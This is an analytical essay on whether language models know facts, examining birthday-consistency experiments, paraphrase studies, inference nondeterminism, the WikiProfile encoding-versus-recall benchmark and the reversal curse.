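A knowing agent should recognise its own earlier answer as correct. Newell's agent keeps its knowledge, so if it gives a date on Monday, it should accept that date on Tuesday unless it has since learned something that changed its mind. It need not remember having answered, since humans forget conversations too. A fair test would show the model the date in a new chat, mixed with wrong dates, because a model might agree with anything the user suggests.

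Finally, an agent that doesn't know the birthday should admit it. This is the least strict of the four predictions, because it depends on two further assumptions. The agent must be able to tell that it doesn't know, and admitting ignorance must serve its goals. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. People also bluff, and they can be sincerely wrong about themselves. Jacomy and Borra point out that humans are often inconsistent without noticing, which is why many research projects have several experts classify the same material.

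A defender of the metaphor could therefore explain Green's birthdays as guesses by an agent, Llama-2-7B, that doesn't know the date. But the guesses look more like partial knowledge than complete ignorance. Of the 21 outputs that contain a full date, 17 have the correct year, 1980, and most of those 17 fall on the fifth or sixth of a month. Jacomy and Borra draw a similar conclusion about ChatGPT's answers on Sumrall, which gave dates in roughly the right period with no sign of awareness that they were vague. A person who knew only the year would normally say "some time in 1980". The agent could still be bluffing about the rest, but then the observer has to ascribe to it a motive for bluffing as well as a gap in its knowledge.

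### Shanahan's warning, and a reply

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, thinks people should be much more careful with words like "knows" and "believes". Saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park is harmless, because nobody takes this seriously enough to reason with the phone. But language models behave so much like people that users can easily take such words literally, and may then expect other human abilities that the models lack.

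Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering system. She might remark that they both knew the answer. Shanahan accepts this as casual talk, but he wants to distinguish the bare language model inside BOT from the whole system.

The bare model, meaning the network and its weights, only predicts how text continues. Shanahan argues that ascribing knowledge of geography to it is a category mistake. "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but knowing this is different from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

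The larger system, BOT, adds software that manages the conversation and a hidden introduction that presents BOT as a knowledgeable assistant. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether BOT has beliefs, but his answer is still no, because beliefs about the world require an ability to update them in light of evidence from the world, which BOT lacks. He finds talk of beliefs more compelling for a system that regularly consults reliable sources and corrects its model, and he doesn't rule out that some future system could have beliefs in the full sense. An assistant that searches the web is closer to this than BOT is, although a search normally doesn't change the model's weights.

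Shanahan accepts that a bare model "stores" or "contains" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. His advice therefore moves people away from the knowing-agent metaphor and towards something like the database metaphor. Green's case is a problem for that metaphor too, because rephrasing the question can change the birthday the model gives for her, which wouldn't happen with an encyclopedia.

He also considers the objection that a network, in learning to predict text, might have developed mechanisms that justify higher-level terms, perhaps including "knowledge" and "belief". He answers that no internal mechanism can make the bare model sensitive to truth, because it cannot check its words against anything outside the text.

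Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of scepticism underestimates what prediction can require, because one good way to predict text about the world is to represent it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to identify the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

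A probe might succeed because the probe, not the model, reconstructs the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers changed the model's internal activity to match a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Saying that the model represents the board is therefore justified in much the same way as saying that an agent knows something, because it helps us predict what will happen. But Othello is a small domain with fixed rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge evidence that the model relies partly on a patchwork of rules of thumb.

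They also cite work on Llama-2 models that is closer to ordinary facts. Gurnee and Tegmark found internal representations of where places are and when events happened, and these held up when the prompts varied. Unstable answers are therefore compatible with some stable information inside the network, though this is far from showing that Llama-2-7B had a stable representation of Green's birthday.

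The findings weaken Shanahan's claim that the bare model only models which words follow which, but they don't show that the model treats any sentence as true. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish representing the world from having beliefs about it, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They think the sensitivity of outputs to small changes in a prompt may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

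## Asking the same question in different words

How serious this threat is depends on how often small changes in a prompt change the answer. The birthdays given for Eva Green aren't enough to show this, because they come from one weak model and concern one actress. The full experiment was much larger, and later studies have used other kinds of questions and stronger models.

### 128 people and 32 wordings

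Jacomy and Borra chose 128 people from Wikipedia's lists of Ethiopians, French people, Japanese people and people from Portland, Oregon. They took 16 men and 16 women from each list, ranging from famous to obscure, and measured fame by each person's page views on the English Wikipedia.

Every prompt was a version of "Using the YYYY-MM-DD format, the precise date Eva Green was born is", with a different name for each person. The wording could vary in five ways: "precise" or "exact", "date" or "day", "was born" or "birth date", the format instruction at the start or later in the sentence, and a capital or small first letter. Two options for each give 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each person.

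They sent the prompts to seven models but counted nine, because they tested Llama-2-7B with two prompt layouts and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, on two dates. That makes 32 × 128 × 9 = 36,864 attempts to retrieve a birth date. They set the temperature to 0 where possible and to 0.01 otherwise.

A program then looked for a date in each output. To score how well the dates for one person agreed, Jacomy and Borra used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If pᵢ is the share of the answers that give date i, the index is

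H = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Suppose 24 of the 32 answers give one date and the other 8 give another. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so

H = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625

This index is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, give the same date. It is 1 when all 32 answers agree and 1/32, or about 0.03, when they all differ. It depends mostly on how many answers give the most common date. If the 8 stray answers had given 8 different dates, the index would have fallen only to 0.57.

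The index counts two dates as different whether they are a day or a century apart, so Jacomy and Borra also measured how spread out the dates for each person were. The average standard deviation was 296 days for GPT-4, 544 days for GPT-3.5 and about 46 years for Llama-2-7B.

### How consistency related to fame and correctness

No model was consistent about everyone. The highest average index was 70.5 per cent, for GPT-4 in July 2023. Answers about famous people agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.72 between fame and consistency across the 128 people. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the index could be expected to reach 80 per cent once a person had roughly 100,000 page views over five years. For text-davinci-003, the figure was about a million page views, and the models from other developers never reached 80 per cent.

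We should expect this if a model learns each birthday separately from the texts that mention it, because a famous person's birthday appears in more texts. Neither metaphor, at least in its simple form, predicts such a gradual change. A database either has a record or lacks one, and an existing record is no less stable when the person is obscure.

Consistent answers were also correct much more often. GPT-4 gave the right birthday in 54.4 per cent of all its outputs, but for 90.8 per cent of the people on whom it was perfectly consistent. The first figure counts every output separately, while the second counts each person once and leaves out everyone for whom GPT-4 gave conflicting dates. The people left out tend to be obscure, and GPT-4 was less likely to get their birthdays right anyway. Asking 32 times therefore did not make GPT-4 more accurate, but it helped to identify the questions GPT-4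 could answer, which is useful to someone with no other way to check.

About one in ten of GPT-4's unanimous answers was wrong, while Falcon-7B was unanimous about 20 people and right about only one of them. Falcon's answers were, if anything, slightly less consistent for famous people. Jacomy and Borra suspect that it generally couldn't retrieve birth dates and that its occasional consistency had some other, unknown cause. A user therefore has to know how good a model is at the task before treating agreement between its answers as evidence that they are correct.

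### What the birthday experiment leaves open

Birthdays are unusually hard for language models, so we can't infer from this experiment how often a model will contradict itself about capitals, authors or employers. The models tested also all date from 2023 or earlier.

The experiment also mixes failures of recall with failures of formatting. A model might produce "1980-07-06", a different date, or no date. Jacomy and Borra left out the outputs without a date before they calculated the index, as a practical system would. Falcon gave no usable date in 1.1 per cent of its outputs, but FLAN-T5, a small Google model, gave none in 98.8 per cent, which left roughly 50 dates for 128 people. FLAN-T5 was "perfectly consistent" on four people without getting any birthdays right. A set containing only one date would count as perfectly consistent because there is no other date to compare it with.

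Leaving out these outputs can change the score considerably even when many dates remain. For Llama-2-7B on Eva Green, the index is 4.69 per cent for all the outputs, but applying the formula to just the 21 full dates gives about 13 per cent. The birthdays the model gives her are very inconsistent by either measure, and the scores differ only because of what the tester counts as an answer.

### Earlier tests with fill-in sentences

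Researchers were measuring this kind of inconsistency before chatbots became popular. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a benchmark that gives each type of fact in LAMA several sentence templates instead of one. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues give an example in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (2023), where a model completes sentences about where the Scottish painter Anne Redpath died. It answers Southampton after "expired at", London after "life ended in" and the correct city, Edinburgh, after "passed away in".

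ParaRel scores consistency as the share of pairs of prompts that lead to the same answer. Jacomy and Borra's index is almost the same, but it also compares each answer with itself. In the example with 24 answers against 8, 304 of the 496 possible pairs agree, which gives 0.613 instead of 0.625. ParaRel also restricts the model to a list of possible answers, which makes agreement more likely, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for birthdays.

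Hagström and colleagues used ParaRel to test whether making models larger or letting them search for documents makes them more consistent. They first removed ambiguous facts. The data gave both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, for example, so a model could have changed its answer without being wrong. That left 21,830 facts of 30 types. They tested LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, and Atlas, a small model that retrieves 20 passages from Wikipedia before it answers.

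| Model | Consistency | Right with the original prompt | Right with every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base, search off | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-base, search on | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Each doubling of LLaMA's size made it only about one percentage point more consistent, and the gains became smaller as the model grew. LLaMA-65B answered correctly three times out of four with the original prompt, but it answered every prompt correctly for only 43 per cent of facts.

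Search helped much more. With it, Atlas-base was slightly more consistent than LLaMA-65B, which has nearly 200 times as many weights. Atlas-base with search turned off isn't an entirely fair comparison, because its developers trained it to work with retrieved passages, but BERT-large, which is about the same size, was no more consistent.

Atlas can consult Wikipedia, but it still gave different answers to about a quarter of the pairs of prompts. It has something much closer to a real database than LLaMA does, but a language model still has to interpret both the question and the retrieved passages. Connecting a model to reliable records therefore reduces inconsistent retrieval but doesn't guarantee consistency as a database would.

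Some of the measured inconsistency came from the test itself. Templates could produce odd English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and models were less consistent on those sentences. Some lists of possible answers overlapped, so a model could be marked inconsistent for giving someone's birthplace as Glasgow and then as Scotland. A better test needs natural questions and some assurance that the different wordings ask for the same thing.

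### A larger test with checked paraphrases

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from four benchmarks and had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase them, either by changing the sentence structure or by adopting a tone such as formal or casual. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a separate program checked that the original and the paraphrase logically implied each other.

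Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark. Changes of meaning may therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second, independent judge on the benchmark where agreement was lowest, and the overall pattern remained.

They tested 13 models on four benchmarks, using greedy decoding. Two of the benchmarks contain factual questions. SimpleQA has short questions with a single correct answer and is the closest of the four to the birthday experiment. TruthfulQA covers subjects that many people hold false beliefs about, so a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it. The other two, GSM8K and MATH-500, contain math problems.

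For the factual questions, a panel of four language models labelled each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Faghih and colleagues then calculated what they call the mismatch rate, the proportion of questions on which the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across the different wordings. They also counted how often the responses to a set of paraphrases received more than one label.

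| Benchmark and model | Correct, original wording (%) | Correct, most common label (%) | Mismatch rate (%) | Sets with conflicting labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
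| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

Across all the models and benchmarks, paraphrasing usually changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Someone who compared only the accuracy scores might conclude that wording hardly matters.

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show that a model's score can stay almost the same across wordings while its results on individual questions change. The published percentages imply that it answered 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording. When each question was given its most common label across wordings instead, 45 of those were no longer correct but 46 others were, so the total rose by one. Another 54 questions moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted". In all, the label changed on 145 questions, or 13.9 per cent, while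 the score changed by a tenth of a percentage point.

Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, lost 22 correct answers on TruthfulQA and gained 22 others, so its accuracy stayed the same even though 23.1 per cent of the labels differed.

A common objection is that the model may have seen the benchmark during training and memorised the answers to questions in their original wording. Memorisation may contribute to the losses on paraphrases, but it doesn't explain the gains, where the model answers a paraphrase correctly after failing on the original question.

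### Factual questions and mathematical problems

In the study, the share of paraphrase sets with conflicting labels reaches 47 per cent on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, each time for a small Qwen-3 model. But a model has to work out the answer to a GSM8K problem, and a change of wording may lead it to make an arithmetical mistake, which is a failure of reasoning. The two metaphors make their clearest predictions about facts, and only the SimpleQA and TruthfulQA results are direct evidence about how models retrieve them.

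Strong models were also much steadier on mathematics. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 13.9 per cent on SimpleQA and 3.1 per cent on GSM8K. This may be partly because GSM8K was easy for it, so few questions were near the limit of its ability. A model can also reach the same answer to a maths problem by several routes, but it usually can't work out an obscure name or date that it has failed to recall.

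Faghih and colleagues also tested the Qwen-3 models with thinking, in which the model generates intermediate text before its final answer. Averaged over the four benchmarks, thinking made the models more accurate and more consistent. On SimpleQA, though, the mismatch rate rose for four of the six Qwen-3 models, and for the largest it rose from 15.0 to 20.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the results with and without thinking cover different numbers of questions, but it gives no reason to think that a method that makes calculations more consistent will do the same for the recall of obscure facts.

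### What the labels miss

Checking for conflicting labels can miss inconsistent retrieval on factual questions. If a model gives three different wrong birthdays in response to three wordings, all three answers receive the label "incorrect", so the set counts as stable. Falcon-7B's single wrong date for Roman Tesfaye and its many wrong dates for Elliott Smith would both count as stable.

This probably explains why GPT-4.1-mini seems so steady on SimpleQA. It answered about 80 per cent of the questions incorrectly, whether original or paraphrased, so most sets could have the same label throughout even if every wrong answer was different.

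The researchers also compared the numbers the models gave to the mathematical problems, and the results show how much this can matter. For the smallest Qwen-3 model on GSM8K, two random wordings of a problem had a 0.23 chance of leading to different labels but a 0.42 chance of leading to different numbers. (These chances are one minus Jacomy and Borra's index.) For GPT-4.1, the chance rose only from 0.08 to 0.10, because the model made few mistakes. The study has no such comparison for SimpleQA, where even the best model was wrong about half the time.

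Labels can also conflict without the model stating two incompatible facts. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting labels in 47.2 per cent of its SimpleQA sets, but only 2.4 per cent of sets contained a correct answer in any wording, so nearly all the conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer. These conflicts still fit neither metaphor, because rewording a question shouldn't make a missing record or a gap in someone's knowledge disappear. But users can more easily protect themselves from a model that sometimes declines to answer than from one that confidently gives two different dates.

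The clearest cases are questions that a model answers correctly in some wordings but not in others. GPT-4.1 answered 49.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording and 25.0 per cent correctly in every wording. Its ordinary score was 38.3 per cent, and about a third of that depended on how the questions happened to be worded.

Faghih and colleagues regard a single correct answer as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, since a random guess would hardly ever be right. But models rarely guess at random. A model that has narrowed the answer to a few candidates may guess the right one after eight or nine attempts. Distinguishing such guesses from unreliable recall requires a different kind of test, such as Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile.

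The researchers also had each model write its own paraphrases of a question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but the instruction also made several models answer questions they would otherwise have declined. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones.

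### Results for stronger models

None of the 13 models is a 2026 frontier model, and the newest from OpenAI, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. Larger Qwen-3 models were generally more consistent than smaller ones, so more capable models may well be more consistent still.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from GPT-5 in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to paraphrase questions so that other models answer them wrongly, even though the meaning stays the same. They rewarded it when a paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B give a false answer, unless DeepSeek-V3 judged that the meaning had changed. They then tested the paraphrases on other models, counting only questions that those models had originally answered correctly.

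One such paraphrase turned 4.5 to 9.9 per cent of GPT-5's correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the question set and the size of the paraphrasing model. With five paraphrases, at least one caused an error on 12 to 26 per cent of the questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the corresponding ranges were 30 to 48 per cent and 71 to 87 per cent.

The paraphrasing model was trained to find wordings that cause errors, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary rewording causes them. Without that training, the same model caused fewer errors in all three models on which Yu and colleagues compared the two versions. DeepSeek-V3 may also have accepted some paraphrases that changed the meaning, which matters more when the error rate is as low as GPT-5's. Still, some paraphrases designed to mislead a far weaker model also misled GPT-5.

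A small medical study had more favourable results. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) used 15 questions about bird flu that members of the public had asked online. The researchers put each question in five forms, which framed the reasoning in different ways, and ran each form 30 times. Both models' answers stayed close in meaning across repetitions and forms. But answers with similar overall meaning can still differ on a date or a number, and 15 questions on a much-discussed subject are weak evidence of how consistently the models answer questions about obscure facts.

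Strong models can be just as consistent when they are wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports on frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking the American law school admission test, which measures reasoning rather than recall. The models gave the same answer in all five attempts on 92 to 97 per cent of questions. They made few errors on the official test but repeated each one in every attempt, so repeating the question would not have exposed any of them. A paraphrase might have exposed some of the errors, since the wording stayed the same throughout.

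Developers can also train for consistency directly, although Jacomy and Borra thought that learning could improve a model's correctness but not its self-consistency. Yu and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases. On one set of factual questions, the share that it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1 to 16.9 per cent, while the share that it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3 to 35.4 per cent. The tuning apparently made the model more reliable at giving answers that it could already sometimes give, without adding many new ones. The improvement carried over to paraphrases written by other models and to a second set of questions.

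This makes it harder to treat inconsistency as a permanent feature of language models. It also complicates comparing a model to a database or a person, because how closely it resembles either may depend on how its developers tuned it.

### When even the identical prompt gives different answers

Comparing a model's answers to two wordings is a fair test only if the model answers each wording the same way every time. Greedy decoding should ensure this, but commercial services don't guarantee it. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs.

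Part of the reason is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds a very large number of terms for every token.

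Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because a program that always adds the same numbers in the same order will always make the same rounding errors. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits the missing part to He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who pointed to the way in which servers group requests:

1. The server processes a user's prompt in a batch with prompts from other people.
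2. The software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch.
3. A different batch can therefore change the last digits of the scores for each possible next token.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes first.
5. The model then continues from a different token, so the rest of the answer can change too.

This process can be deterministic, with the same batch producing exactly the same output every time, but users can't see or control whose prompts share a batch with theirs. A busy database may take longer to return Eva Green's birthday, but other people's queries won't change the date it returns.

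In tests on several kinds of chip, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run changes in probability were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. It also reports effects on the generated text at temperatures above zero. With greedy decoding, a shift in probability changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can happen when the top two scores are close.

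This is a possible source of error in the paraphrase studies. Faghih and colleagues attribute changes in the answers to the wording because they used greedy decoding, but they ran the GPT models through OpenAI's service, so some of the 145 changes on SimpleQA could have happened even with the same wording. To find out how many, they would have needed to repeat each unchanged question several times and subtract that variation. The bird flu study's design would allow this. Other people's requests are a much less likely explanation for the different birthdays given for Eva Green, because Jacomy and Borra ran their local models on their own graphics card.

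Engineers can remove this variation by writing software that adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that do this to produce identical outputs. Repeating a prompt on such a system gives the same answer, but rewording it can still change the answer. For example, Llama-2-7B could give February every time for "precise" and March every time for "exact".

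## Facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, it may have the fact in its weights but not recall it reliably, or the correct answer may have been a lucky guess. Calderon and colleagues, of Google Research and the Technion, designed WikiProfile to find out whether a model lacks a fact or has it and can't recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, asking ten questions about each.

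### Ten questions about one fact

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in their training text. Gemini-2.5-Pro selected the facts, wrote the questions and checked them with Google Search. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it had several possible answers.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Love and Money comes first in the article, so Paterson is the answer to the direct questions and the band is the answer to the reverse questions.

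| What the questions test | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the article from just before Paterson's name, or answer a direct question that follows the same text |
| Knowledge, direct | 2 | Name the bassist without seeing the article |
| Knowledge, reverse | 2 | Name the band without seeing the article |
| Recognition | 4 | Answer the four knowledge questions by choosing from four options |

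The direct question and the reverse question each come in two versions, one with wording close to the article's and one in everyday language.

The model answers each question eight times, and a grading program marks the answers. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Vague and missing answers don't count towards the grade. A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and knows it if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

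Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off for the encoding questions, so that the model has less opportunity to work out the answer from other facts. They ask the knowledge questions both with and without thinking. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
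- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model doesn't encode the fact but answers correctly with thinking, perhaps by combining other facts or guessing.

### What the 13 models could recall

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models.

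| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

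Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26 per cent of the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent. With thinking, the figures fell to 11 and 12 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 25 to 33 per cent for the failures without thinking, but the detailed results add up to 25.8 and 33.7, and Calderon and colleagues use 26 to 34 in their summary of August 2026.)

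The high encoding rates apply to facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy. They don't show that GPT-5 encodes 95 per cent of everything in its training text, and it may well not encode a fact that appears there only once.

Newer models weren't always better at direct recall. GPT-4.1 recalled more facts without thinking than either GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.1 only with thinking.

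Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves what it encodes more than what it can recall. They base this on Google's Gemma 3 family, where encoding failures fall from 85 per cent of facts in the smallest model to 23 per cent in the largest, while recall failures rise from 13 to 32 per cent. But a model can only fail to recall a fact that it encodes, and the smallest model, Gemma3-1B, encodes so few that it had little chance to fail in this way. The share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly in fact rises with size, from about 6 per cent to 24, 37 and 47 per cent.

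### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model can pass the encoding test with one success out of two, but it needs four out of four to pass the knowledge test. This would produce a gap even if seeing the article made no difference at all. Suppose a model has a 93 per cent chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and its errors are independent. Then it would

- encode 1 − 0.07² = 99.5 per cent of the facts
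- know 0.93⁴ = 74.8 per cent of the facts

That gap of about 25 percentage points is nearly as large as Gemini-3-Pro's, although this imaginary model has no special difficulty with recall.

Errors on the four knowledge questions needn't be independent. If all of the model's errors fell on the same 7 per cent of facts, it would know the other 93 per cent. But GPT-5's direct and reverse results are fairly close to independent of each other. Of the facts it encoded, it passed both direct questions on 82.9 per cent and both reverse questions on 74 per cent. If those results were independent, it would have passed all four questions on about 61 per cent of facts, and it actually passed them on about 65 per cent. Much of the gap therefore comes from requiring success in both directions.

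Leaving out the reverse questions gives a fairer comparison, because both encoding questions ask for the item that the article names second. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions on 17 per cent of the facts it encoded. If the two wordings are equally hard, it failed each one on 9 to 17 per cent of those facts, depending on how often it failed both. That is still a substantial error rate, but well below a third.

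These errors are good evidence that a wrong answer doesn't always mean a missing fact. The answers are mostly names, dates and numbers that are hard to guess, and GPT-5 gave the right one more often than not under another prompt. The article text narrows the possibilities, so some successes on the encoding questions may be educated guesses. But if the text usually gave the answer away, Gemma3-1B would have appeared to encode more than 14 per cent of the facts.

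The profiles can't show how much the article itself helps. To measure that, we would need to compare GPT-5's results on one direct question with and without the article text before it, keeping both separate from its results on other questions.

The definitions also affect the comparison between rare and popular facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), an unsigned essay about the study, accepts that the definitions make some gap between encoding and recall inevitable. But it argues that they can't explain why rare and popular facts differ so much more in recall than in encoding.

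Independent errors on each question can explain most of the gap in recall between rare and popular facts. If a model passed each question 89 per cent of the time for rare facts and 96 per cent for popular ones, with independent errors, it would know 63 per cent of the rare facts and 85 per cent of the popular ones. It would encode about 99 per cent of the rare facts and 100 per cent of the popular ones. A difference of seven points per question would therefore become 22 points for knowledge and only one point for encoding. The weakness on rare facts is still real, and is consistent with the birthday experiment, but it may be much smaller than it appears from the recall figures.

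Calderon and colleagues rule out some other explanations. Encoding stays close to saturation in the strongest models even when they raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so the result doesn't depend on counting answers that were right only slightly more often than wrong. A second grading program, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2 per cent of sampled responses.

They also report that wording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. The tests compared a model's overall success with each wording, not whether it succeeded on the same facts. These results are therefore compatible with Faghih and colleagues' finding that a model's score can stay nearly the same while its results on many individual questions change.

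### Why the direction of a question matters

To answer a direct question, a model has to combine the subject, such as the band Love and Money, with the relation, here its founding bassist. Meng and colleagues' experiment with the Space Needle suggests that feed-forward steps in the middle layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. The rest of the question indicates which part of that information is relevant. Later steps then have to combine the subject information with the relation at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

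A reverse question names Paterson but not the band, so the model can't start from the information its weights connect to "Love and Money". It needs an association from Paterson to the band, which training may not have created, because a model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. A sentence that mentions the band before Paterson trains the model to predict Paterson from the band, but not the band from Paterson.

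Berglund and colleagues called the resulting failure the reversal curse. They tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, some with the name first and others with the description first. When a prompt reversed the order, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment with six chat models and added multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25 per cent. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

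| Order in training | Open: name given | Open: description given | Multiple choice: name given | Multiple choice: description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

The model did well on open questions that followed the order of the training text and very badly on those that reversed it. When the training text put names first, the model could still choose the right name from a list.

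The effect is much weaker for Wikipedia facts, probably because real training text often states a fact in both orders. GPT-5 scored about nine points lower on reverse questions than on direct ones, whereas Llama-3-8B's score fell by more than 90 points after training on text that put names first.

Swapping the two items in a fact, such as a person and their birth date, doesn't always produce a valid reverse question, so Calderon and colleagues' question about a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival also names its director. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) raises the same problem.

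The wording of a fact in the training text can affect whether a model recalls it, as order can. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one form, the models could memorise it and still fail to answer questions about the person. Training on reworded and reordered versions made the facts much easier to extract. This may be another reason models recall popular facts more reliably, since people write about them in more ways.

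### Recognising an answer without producing it

WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions gave a result similar to Lin and colleagues' first row. When the models had to produce an answer, nearly all did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When they could choose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the connection in both directions and the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

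The second row of Lin and colleagues' results suggests another explanation, that the model learned the connection in only one direction. After training on descriptions first, Llama-3-8B scored 86.1 when it had to produce a name, but only slightly better than chance when it chose one from a list. If it had learned the connection in both directions, seeing the right answer shouldn't have made the question harder.

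Lin and colleagues found that their models usually start from names when recalling facts. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, most of the facts had a name as the subject, even when the question gave a description. A multiple-choice question that asks for a name lists four names, so the model can recall what it has learned about each person instead of having to recall a name from the description. This works if the training sentences put the name first, but fails if they put the description first, because the model then can't get from the names to the descriptions.

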